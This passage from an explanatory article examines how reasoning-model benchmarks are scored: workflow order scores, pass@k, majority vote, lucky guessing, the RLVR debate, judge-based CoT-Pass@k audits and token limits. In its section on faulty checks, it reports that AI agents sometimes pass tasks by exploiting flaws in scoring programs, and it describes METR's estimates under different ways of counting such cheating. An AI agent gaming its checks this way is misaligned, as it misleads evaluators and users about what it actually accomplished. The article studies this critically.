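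Pairwise concordance also has the weakness of any comparison with a single list. If every pair counts, including pairs whose order is free, B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C both have five of six pairs in order. Dependency satisfaction avoids this, and *MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for workflows with branches. Its benchmark contains 100 small software projects in which a workflow calls a series of tools. In one task, a model has to reconstruct the workflow from shuffled steps with their names hidden. For branching workflows, the order score is the share of reference dependencies the response satisfies, multiplied by the share of steps it includes. For linear workflows, it is the overlap with the reference sequence, multiplied by the same share of steps.

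The multiplication stops a nearly empty response from scoring well, but it can penalize the same omission twice. If a response to the dinner plan lists B, A, C and leaves out D, it satisfies two of the three dependencies and includes three of the four steps. Its score would be 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5, even though the steps it lists are in a valid order.

The 11 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 79.8% and 96.5% on order. These scores are probably high partly because the models received all the steps and didn't have to find them. In a second task, the same models had to write the second half of a workflow and a program to run it, and the best produced a working result for 57 of 100 projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.5% on order in the first task but succeeded on only 15 projects in the second. The tasks are different, so these results don't show that most well-ordered workflows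 fail. But the most common error in the failed runs was passing a tool the wrong kind of input, which no order score would detect.

The following responses to a ten-step plan with one correct order show how far order and completeness can diverge.

| Response | Pairs in order | Steps found | Chain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 3 and 7 only | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Steps 1 to 9 | 36/36 = 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
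| All ten, with two neighbours swapped | 44/45 = 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All ten, with one replaced by an irrelevant step | 36/36 = 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All ten in reverse | 0/45 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The order score alone ranks the response with two of the ten steps above the one with all ten and a single ordering error. The two-step response would also get a perfect order score half the time if it listed its steps at random. Chain F1 corrects the ranking, but gives 0.90 both to the response with a swap and to the one with an irrelevant step. Reporting the order score alongside the share of steps found distinguishes these cases. A response with fewer than two matched steps has no order score because there are no pairs to compare, so an average needs to be reported with the number of responses it covers.

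## Pass@k and majority vote: what repeated sampling hides

Pass@256 and the majority vote in the results above score a batch of samples instead of a single response. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses passes the check. The majority-vote score is 1 if the most frequent result among the $k$ responses is right, and 0 otherwise. Both work with any check, whether of the number, the sequence or the output of a program, and both miss the errors that the check misses.

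### Estimating pass@k

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python functions. They wrote 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs the function on an input and checks the result. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

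If each response to a problem is right with probability $s$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-s)^k.$$

The true $s$ is unknown, so it takes some care to estimate this. Drawing $k$ responses and looking for a right one gives only a 0 or a 1 for each problem, which is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew $n$ responses, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counted the number $c$ that were right. They then worked out what share of all possible groups of $k$ responses would include a right one. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ groups in total, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong responses, so the estimate for one problem is

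$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If fewer than $k$ responses are wrong, every group of $k$ contains a right one and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average estimate over its problems.

Suppose two of ten responses are correct and $k$ is 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain only wrong responses, so the pass@3 estimate is 64/120, or 0.53. The estimate is unbiased because any three of the ten independent responses are also independent of each other, so each group's chance of containing a correct response equals the true pass@3. Averaging over the groups reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

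Putting the observed success rate, 0.2, straight into the first formula gives $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. The result is too low on average because the calculation amounts to drawing three responses from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same wrong response can turn up more than once.

The binomial coefficients become huge for large batches, but most of their factors cancel. When at least $k$ responses are wrong, the estimate equals

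$$1 - \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{i}\right),$$

which a program can calculate one factor at a time. In the example, the product is $6/9 \times 7/10 = 0.47$.

Averaging no longer helps when $k$ equals $n$, as in the pass@256 scores of Alam and Rastogi, because only one group of $k$ samples is possible.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes responses more varied, which helps when only one of 100 has to be right, even if the average response gets worse. Comparing two models at large $k$ therefore partly measures how varied their responses are.

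### Why a majority vote can't beat pass@k

A majority vote can be right only if at least one sample is right, so its score can't exceed pass@k on the same samples. This holds however ties are broken, because a tie-break only chooses among answers already sampled.

Alam and Rastogi report a pass@256 of about 0.60 for the scheduling models trained on sequences, which is inconsistent with the vote score of 0.72 if both come from the same samples. A schedule must appear among the samples to win the vote, yet on 462 test instances these scores would mean that the correct schedule appeared on only about 277 and won on about 333.

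The 0.60 is more likely to be wrong. It appears only in a passing comparison with the sorting scores, while the vote scores are part of the main results for these models. It is also close to the 0.64 reported for the model trained on the number alone, so it may come from the wrong model. If the vote scores are correct, the true pass@256 is at least 0.72.

Pass@k can be far higher than majority-vote accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is 3, and a model answers "3" in 30% of its responses, "4" in 40% and various other numbers in the rest. With 256 samples, pass@k is practically 1, but "4" will win nearly every vote. As $k$ grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any problem the model has some chance of getting right, while majority-vote accuracy approaches 1 only if the correct answer is the model's most likely one.

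In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured this difference on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They drew up to 10,000 responses to each problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried to pick one answer from each batch, by majority vote or with a reward model that scored the responses. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct. The right answer was almost always in the batch, but the selection methods missed it on more than half of the problems.

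Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of choosing the best sample with an oracle that already knows the tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions, solved 77.5% of their problems when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 samples passed the tests. It solved 44.5% when they kept only the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, compared with 37.7% when it generated a single sample.

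Pass@k assumes an oracle that can pick out a correct attempt, and how realistic that is depends on the task. A programmer with a good set of tests can run them on 100 attempts and keep one that passes, so pass@100 estimates how often they would get a working program. Someone with a new mathematics problem has no answer key and has to choose among conflicting answers, so pass@k gives only an upper limit on how often they could choose correctly.

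### How far guessing goes

Pass@k needs only one right response, so a model that guesses gets $k$ chances. If it guesses among $m$ equally likely options and one is right, the chance of at least one right answer is $1-(1-1/m)^k$.

| Blind guess | Options | Samples | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.64 |
| A number from 1 to 16 | 16 | 256 | more than 0.9999999 |
| Five items out of 16 | 4,368 | 256 | 0.06 |
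| An integer from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 0.64 |

When the number of samples is about the same as the number of options, a guesser gets at least one correct answer about 63–64% of the time. The last row is relevant to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular source of test problems, because its answers are integers from 0 to 999 and researchers often draw 1,024 samples. Models don't guess uniformly. They may favour plausible values, which makes a correct answer more likely, or repeat the same wrong value, which makes it less likely.

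On activity scheduling, Alam and Rastogi's untrained model had a pass@256 near 1 for the numerical answer, though its majority-vote answer was correct on only 24% of instances. Random guessing between 1 and 16 would do equally well on pass@256, so the score is almost no evidence that the model could schedule. Alam and Rastogi attribute the score to the small range of possible answers. The model trained on the numerical answer had a slightly lower pass@256 because its answers were more consistent, which gave it fewer chances to hit the right number by accident.

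Scoring the sequence makes guessing much harder only on long lists. For a list of five items, 256 random picks of a non-empty subset would almost certainly include the right one. The chance falls to 63% for eight items, 22% for ten, 6% for twelve and 0.4% for sixteen. A pass@256 score on sequences is therefore easier to interpret when researchers report it separately for each list length.

Guessing can inflate pass@k even for a model that sometimes reasons properly. Suppose that on a hard problem, 0.1% of its responses have sound working and the right answer, and another 2% have the right answer by luck. Graded on the answer alone, its pass@256 is 0.996, but it would be 0.23 if only the sound responses counted. At $k=1$ the scores are 0.021 and 0.001, so the guesses add two percentage points at $k=1$ and 77 at $k=256$.

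Some of the results in *Large Language Monkeys* may have this cause. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got MATH problems right with 0.27% of single samples, but its coverage rose to 57% with 10,000 samples. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problems with the same number of samples. Brown and colleagues suggest that the Pythia training data contained less code. But a MATH response also only had to end with the right answer, while a CodeContests program had to pass its test cases.

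Repeated sampling can produce real solutions too, since it also helps on tasks that a model can't solve by guessing a number. The coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose on problems that required a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250.

### Does training add abilities or only make them easier to sample?

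In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to test what RLVR adds to a model. They reasoned that if a trained model can solve a problem that the original can't solve in hundreds of attempts, training has probably added a new ability. If the original sometimes solves it, training may only have made an existing ability easier to sample.

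The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models, which had only been through pretraining, with versions trained further by RLVR. The RLVR models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at $k=128$.

The table shows results from one of their own training runs, which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. All values are percentages.

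| Training steps | Training set, pass@1 | Training set, pass@256 | Test set, pass@1 | Test set, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

During RLVR training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell, even on the training problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct responses more frequent without adding new reasoning, and that the base model sets an upper limit on what the trained model can do. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, their base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. A model trained on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, however, scored higher than its base model at every $k$. So pass@k can detect new abilities when a model acquires them from a teacher.

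Their results include exceptions. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the model in the table reached a pass@256 of 97.2% after 150 steps, against 96.2% for the base model. On the Omni-MATH test set, three of the six training algorithms they compared slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256. These differences amount to about five problems or fewer and could easily be noise. The fall from 69.1% to 63.9% is harder to dismiss as noise, because it amounts to about 43 of the 821 test problems and grew throughout the run.

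Pass@256 can also understate what a model is able to solve. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it within 256, so the problem would usually count as outside the model's abilities, though a larger budget would probably put it inside. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given an astronomical number of samples, and they limit their claim to what a model can reach with a practical budget. By that standard, training that raised the success rate from one in 100,000 to one in ten would appear to add a new ability, although it had only changed the probabilities.

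Other researchers have reported different results. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, cite work in which training raised pass@k for $k$ up to 1,024, and other work that found new reasoning patterns after training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reported higher scores on both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then trains it by reinforcement learning. Since the new patterns come from the teacher, this fits Yue and colleagues' result for DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The curriculum result is evidence that a training programme can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model, but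 not that outcome rewards alone can do so.

### Were the base models guessing?

Wen and colleagues object that base models often reach right answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning. A base model's responses are usually more varied than a trained model's, so 1,024 samples may include more distinct answers and be more likely to include a right one by luck. Wen and colleagues also computed a score they call CoT-Pass@k, which counts a response only if its answer is right and a judge model marked its reasoning chain as correct. The trained model scored higher than the base model at every $k$ they tested.

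Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and offered evidence against it. They raised the temperature of a trained model until its responses were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so variety was at most part of the explanation. They also found much the same pattern on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

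Finally, they used a procedure from Brown and colleagues to read the reasoning behind rare right answers. They selected problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and looked for at least one correct chain of reasoning.

| Problems | Base model: solved with a correct chain | Trained model: solved with a correct chain |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
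| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Before the AIME check, the researchers asked the base model to answer without reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right, because those might be easy to guess. This left 18 of the 30 problems. They also excluded one of the seven problems the base model solved, because its chain of thought skipped steps and they couldn't decide whether the reasoning was correct.

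These checks are evidence against the lucky-guess explanation, since the base model had no more unsupported solutions than the trained one. But the samples are tiny, and a difference of one problem in six is weak evidence of which model guesses more. Yue and colleagues' case depends partly on a four-problem lead on AIME.

Deciding whether a chain is correct isn't simple either. Yue and colleagues present as correct a base-model solution to a problem about the 900 residents of Aimeville. Everyone there has candy hearts, while 195 people have a diamond ring, 367 have golf clubs and 562 have a garden spade. Counting all four items, 437 people have exactly two and 234 have exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four.

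Adding up the owners of each item counts a resident with two items twice, one with three items three times and one with all four four times. If $X$ residents own all four, removing the extra counts gives

$$900 = (195 + 367 + 562 + 900) - 437 - 2 \times 234 - 3X.$$

The four ownership figures add up to 2,024, and the next two terms remove 905, which leaves 1,119. Subtracting 900 gives $3X = 219$, so $X$ is 73. After two failed attempts, the base model set up this equation correctly but wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. Both numbers were 100 too low, so the errors cancelled and the model still got 73.

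Yue and colleagues accepted the chain, which used a sound method but got the arithmetic wrong. A stricter marker might reject it. Although this is a single example, it shows that the counts in the table depend on how strict the marker is.

Wang, Yang and colleagues used a stricter written standard in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They counted a response as a false positive if it reached the right answer but skipped an essential step, made a logical error, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. A miscalculation could count even if another error cancelled it, although markers were allowed to ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer.

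Their examples include a Llama-3.1-70B response to an AIME problem that described seven steps without doing any of the calculations and then stated the right answer, 245. In another, a Qwen model had to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $|ax^2+bx+c|$ is at most 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. It assumed that the quadratic equalled 1, −1 and 1 at $x = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$, and got the right answer, 17. It checked that the resulting coefficients met the condition but never showed that no others give a larger sum.

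Wang and colleagues marked responses by hand at different sample sizes. More samples raised both the automatic and manual scores but didn't close the gap between them. False positives made up a larger share of the problems counted as solved under pass@k than under a method that picks the response a reward model scores highest. They were also more common on harder problems, and the general-purpose Llama models produced more of them on AIME than the Qwen models built for mathematics.

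The pass@k result matches the arithmetic above. As $k$ increases, pass@k counts as solved more problems that a model rarely gets right, and on those problems lucky answers can easily outnumber sound ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores may greatly overstate the true limit of repeated sampling. They didn't test models that write long reasoning chains, so their results may not apply to current systems.

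Their findings don't contradict the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who counted a problem as properly solved if any response with the right answer also had correct reasoning. Many of the other right answers could still be false positives. For example, if a model gave three right answers to a problem and only one had sound reasoning, the problem would still count.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for lucky guesses without grading each step. They cut a reasoning chain at different points and had the model continue from each cut 128 times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer is the chain's "potential" at that point. The potential should rise after a useful step. In a lucky guess, it stays near zero until the end, because the earlier steps didn't make the right answer more likely.

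They measured how often this late spike appeared in right responses to AIME 2024 problems that a model didn't always solve.

| Model | Right responses with a late spike |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% |

On AIME 2025, removing these responses lowered the pass@k scores of the two Qwen2.5 models considerably. When Bachmann and colleagues read the chains, they found that late spikes were almost always guesses. But the method can't detect every unsound response, because the potential may be high from early on if a model uses a wrong approach that reliably gives the right answer.

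The zero for Qwen3-32B suggests that random guessing is less of a problem for stronger reasoning models, at least on problems like these. It is a larger problem for the older Qwen2.5 models, which supplied much of the evidence in the dispute. Guessing therefore probably explains some of the base models' advantage at large $k$, but the programming results make it unlikely that guessing explains all of it.

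### Scores that require repeated success

At k = 256, pass@k gives a problem the same credit whether one response is right or all 256 are. Several alternatives measure how reliably a model succeeds.

Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ responses are correct. If $c$ of $n$ responses are correct, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, by the same counting argument as for pass@k. G-Pass@k requires only a chosen share of the $k$ responses to be correct. Cover@tau, from *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), is the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least a threshold tau.

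Two hypothetical models each answer two problems ten times. Model A is right every time on one problem and never on the other. Model B is right five times on each.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pass@4 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Pass^4 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| G-Pass@4, at least three of four right | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |

For model B, 5 of the 210 possible groups of four responses are entirely wrong and 5 are entirely right, so its pass@4 is 205/210 and its pass^4 is 5/210. B is better if someone can check four attempts and keep a correct one, while A is better if every attempt has to be correct or if the user needs to know which problems the model can solve.

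The dispute over RLVR involves a similar trade-off. In Yue and colleagues' results, training increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. Pass@256 reflects only the increase in unsolved problems, while Cover@tau with a high threshold would mainly reflect the increase in reliably solved ones.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends estimating the underlying success rate and its uncertainty instead. If we assume beforehand that all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the estimate after $c$ right responses out of $n$ is $(c+1)/(n+2)$. For the problem model A solved in ten responses out of ten, this gives 11/12, or about 0.92. The central 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to nearly 1, so the result is compatible with a model that fails a quarter of the time. Reporting this interval makes it harder to mistake a small difference between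 models for a real one.

None of these scores depends on the reasoning chain. They are good at ruling out lucky guesses, since someone who guesses a number from 1 to 16 has about one chance in 65,000 of being right four times in a row. But they can't rule out a wrong method that gives the same answer every time. Someone who always writes "3" for the length of the longest increasing subsequence has a pass^k of 1 on every list where the answer is 3.

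### When the check itself is wrong

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can pass by cheating, just as a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, an agent might exploit a flaw in the scoring program and pass without doing the task. How researchers count such runs can matter more than how many samples they draw.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust.

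An outcome-only check would produce the highest figure, about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs with cheating can also mislead. If an agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, discarding those runs removes many of its likely failures and makes the remaining runs look better.

A check can also mark correct answers wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct couldn't reach full coverage on a sample of GSM8K because the stored answer to one problem was wrong. A model would get no credit for solving that problem correctly, no matter how many times it did so.

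In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that uses tests to decide whether a model's fix works. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

 

Drawing more samples doesn't reliably solve this problem. If a test requires a detail that isn't in the task description, most correct fixes will fail, but one of several hundred may happen to include it. Pass@k would then rise with $k$ even if every fix were correct.

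## Checking the reasoning chain: judges, programs and causal tests

Wen and colleagues responded to Yue and colleagues with CoT-Pass@k, a version of pass@k that counts a correct answer only if a judge model also approves the reasoning chain behind it.

### Counting only approved chains

The formula is the pass@k estimator with one number replaced. If $d$ of $n$ responses have both a right answer and an approved chain, then

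$$\text{CoT-Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose four of ten responses are right and the judge approves the chain of only one of them. Pass@3 is then 0.83 and CoT-Pass@3 is 0.30. CoT-Pass@3 can never exceed Pass@3, and the gap between them comes entirely from the judge rejecting chains that led to right answers.

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. It was prompted to look for calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and missing steps, then answer yes or no. It judged every chain three times. Wen and colleagues computed the score under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority or all three.

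Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model after RLVR. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up on pass@k as $k$ grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k at every $k$ up to 1,024. The result was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model also soon found approved solutions. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained only on math problems with integer answers.

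They also repeated the training and judged reasoning chains during it. The share of correct answers whose chains the judge approved rose slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge still found faults in a substantial fraction of the responses.

All of this depends on the judge, so Wen and colleagues read some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand. In one problem, four points on the hyperbola $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$ form a rhombus $ABCD$ whose diagonals cross at the origin, and the task is to find the greatest number that is less than $BD^2$ for every such rhombus. The base model reached the correct answer, 480, through two errors, both of which the judge flagged. It first assumed that the rhombus was a square, for which $BD^2$ would be 960. It then placed a corner of the square at $(a/2,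 a/2)$, where $a$ is the length of the diagonal. That point is too far from the origin, and using it halved the result to 480.

Cases like this show that the judge can catch serious faults behind a right answer. They don't show how often it misses them, because the published cases are ones where the reasoning was already known to be flawed. When the three verdicts disagree, the loosest rule approves the chain and the strictest rejects it, so one of them must be correct. Little can therefore be concluded from Wen and colleagues' finding that every difficult case they studied got the correct verdict under at least one of the three rules. Repetition helps only against random mistakes. A judge that wrongly approves a chain 30% of the time, independently on each reading, will do so all three times in only 2.7% of cases. If it can't detect a certain kind of error, it will approve the chain every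 time.

### Solutions with planted errors

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by planting errors in solutions. They started with 720 responses from two small Qwen3.5 models, all with correct answers. The mathematics problems came from five sets: AIME 2026 in English, in Turkish and in Portuguese, a Turkish olympiad, and Portuguese school exams. A program made four altered copies of each response.

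- The first copy had one number changed, somewhere between 40% and 70% of the way through. The program never picked a number that appeared in the question or the answer.
- In the second, the last quarter of the chain was missing and the right answer followed directly.
- The third had a wrong final answer after an untouched chain.
- In the fourth, the same wrong number replaced the right answer everywhere in the chain as well.

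Every wrong number was close to the original, for example one or two higher, or with two digits swapped. Three judges then read all 3,600 versions using Wen and colleagues' prompt, with two added lines for the Turkish and Portuguese problems. Each judge gave three verdicts per version, and the majority verdict counted. One judge, R1-distill, is the one Wen and colleagues used, and the other two are larger.

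| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the chain | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the chain missing | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer carried through the chain | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number inside the chain made no measurable difference to approval. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the 95% interval for the effect lies within 1.5 points of zero. Removing text lowered approval by 3 to 8 points, but the cut was visible, so a chain that stopped short more naturally might have lowered it less. A wrong final answer greatly lowered approval from V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, but R1-distill still approved most of the copies with wrong answers.

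The last two rows best show how the judges decide. A copy with the wrong answer carried through the chain contains more incorrect mathematics than one with only the last line changed, so a judge that checked the steps should approve it less often. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 instead approved such copies more often. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mainly check whether the chain and the answer agree, and that none of the three judges reliably detects the planted errors.

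CoT-Pass@k uses the judge only on responses with correct answers, so the two rows with wrong answers don't measure errors in the score. The first three rows are directly relevant to the score because their answers are correct and only a flaw in the chain can justify a rejection.

Requiring three approvals didn't help either. Under that rule, R1-distill accepted 36% of the unchanged solutions and 42% of those with a changed number. Both rates were low partly because about one in six of its judgments ended without a verdict. It also gave both approvals and rejections on 22% of the unchanged solutions for which it reached three verdicts.

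### Could an edited number pass as a slip?

A lenient marker who sees "37" where the next line clearly uses 73 might take it for a typing error and approve the solution. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used the changed numbers. If later steps didn't use them, the argument may have remained sound apart from one line. Most of the chains were also long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens outside the Portuguese exams, and some edited numbers may have been in attempts that the model later abandoned.

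Taşaltı and colleagues reply that leniency about slips can't explain the results for copies with the wrong answer carried through. Those copies contain more errors than the ones with only a wrong last line, yet two of the judges accepted them more often. This is good evidence that agreement with the answer affects those two judges. It doesn't show what the judges would do with a right answer that rests on a broken method, like the square in the hyperbola problem, and it doesn't apply to R1-distill, which accepted fewer of the carried-through copies.

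The prompt includes instructions to check computational accuracy and decide whether the reasoning is free of errors, so the judge should arguably have counted even a slip. A more demanding test would insert an error in a step that later steps depend on, carry it through the chain and then restore the right answer at the end. A program can do this for arithmetic problems by recalculating each later line.

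### The shrinking gap on newer models

If a judge tends to approve chains that agree with their answers, CoT-Pass@k should be close to pass@k for any model whose chains usually agree with its answers. Taşaltı and colleagues compared four older models, all Qwen2.5, with six newer ones from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, using Qwen3.6 as the judge for both groups. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older models (95% interval 16.4 to 23.0) and 4.1 for the newer ones (2.7 to 5.5). With a single sample, the gaps were almost the same, 2.7 points for the older models and 2.0 for the newer ones.

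The judge approved 61.6% of the older models' right answers and 94.8% of the newer models'. The newer models also tended to solve a problem many times in 64 attempts, and a problem counts if the judge approves at least one solution. If a problem has 40 right answers and the judge approves each with a probability of one half, the chance that it rejects all 40 is about one in a trillion. Most rejections on problems that a model solves often therefore don't affect CoT-Pass@64, even when the rejections are correct.

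That doesn't explain the whole difference, because among problems with only one or two right answers, the judge still approved 23% of the older models' chains and 66% of the newer models'. Size isn't the cause among the older models, since the gap was at least as large for Qwen2.5-32B as for the 7B version. But the newer models all had at most nine billion parameters, and the comparison can't show which change in their training caused the difference.

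The approval rates also suggest that judges respond to more than the answer. All the responses in this comparison had right answers, yet the judge rejected more than a third of the older models' chains. Four judges gave average gaps between 19.7 and 21.5 points for those models. They must all have responded to something in the text, perhaps missing steps or faults much cruder than a changed digit. But their agreement doesn't show that they were right, since they may share the same biases.

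Wen and colleagues' main comparison used a Qwen2.5 base model, from the generation on which the score does differ from pass@k. The audit doesn't overturn their result, but it weakens the inference that chains the judge approved are correct. The judge could have approved more of the trained model's chains because their reasoning was sounder, or because they were written more fully and fluently. A fair test would insert the same errors into chains from both models and compare how often the judge caught them.

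### How token limits change the score

A judgment that runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict can't count as an approval, so a low token limit can make a chain look rejected when no judge rejected it. Taşaltı and colleagues found this mostly with one judge, Gemma 4, which hit its limit of 16,384 tokens on 33–54% of its judgments of Qwen3.5 solutions to the competition problems. For four newer models that reasoned at length before answering, the average gap was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 with Qwen3.6 judging the same solutions. Counting every unfinished judgment as an approval removed 92.7% of Gemma 4's gap. The token limit accounts for at most that share, because some of those judgments would have ended in rejection.

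Token limits on the models that write the solutions can also distort scores. With extended reasoning turned on and a limit of 16,384 tokens, the two Qwen3.5 models hit the limit on 86.7% of their attempts at the English AIME problems, and their pass@64 fell from 91.7% to 40.0%. On the Turkish versions it fell only from 88.3% to 85.0%, so a reader who saw just these scores might think the models were much better at mathematics in Turkish. With a limit of 65,536 tokens, pass@64 on the English problems rose to 96.7%. The gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was exactly zero at both limits.

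Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judged score publish the judge's response to planted errors. They also recommend reporting the score next to ordinary pass@k at more than one token limit, with extended reasoning on and off. The planted-error test has to be run only once per judge, whereas using Qwen3.6 or Gemma 4 as the judge nearly doubled the tokens in their main evaluation.

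### Steps that a program can check

Judges have to interpret ordinary prose, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a step is wrong. A program can check the steps instead when each one has a fixed meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it and the resulting path. They call the record a trace and the path a plan.

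The search method, A*, keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of finished cells. At each step it takes the open cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal, moves it to the closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. The trace records each addition as "create" and each closing as "close", followed by the cell's coordinates and the two distances. When the search closes the goal, the path can be read back from the lists.

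The checking program replays a model's trace on its own copy of the lists. The trace fails if it enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closes a cell that isn't open or never closes the goal. It also fails if the path it found differs from the model's plan. The program scores the plan separately and counts any legal path to the goal as correct, even if a shorter one exists.

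Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on correct traces and others on traces shuffled among the problems. In the shuffled data, each maze kept its own correct path but came with the record of a search through a different maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces: right plans | Valid traces among those | Swapped traces: right plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
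| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but in these tests they found at least as many paths as the models trained on correct traces. A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces found only 10.0%. So writing a trace helped a great deal, even when the model had learned from traces that belonged to other mazes.

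When only some of the training traces were swapped, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than their meaning. The irrelevant traces may have given the network more steps of computation before it produced a path, but the experiment doesn't test this.

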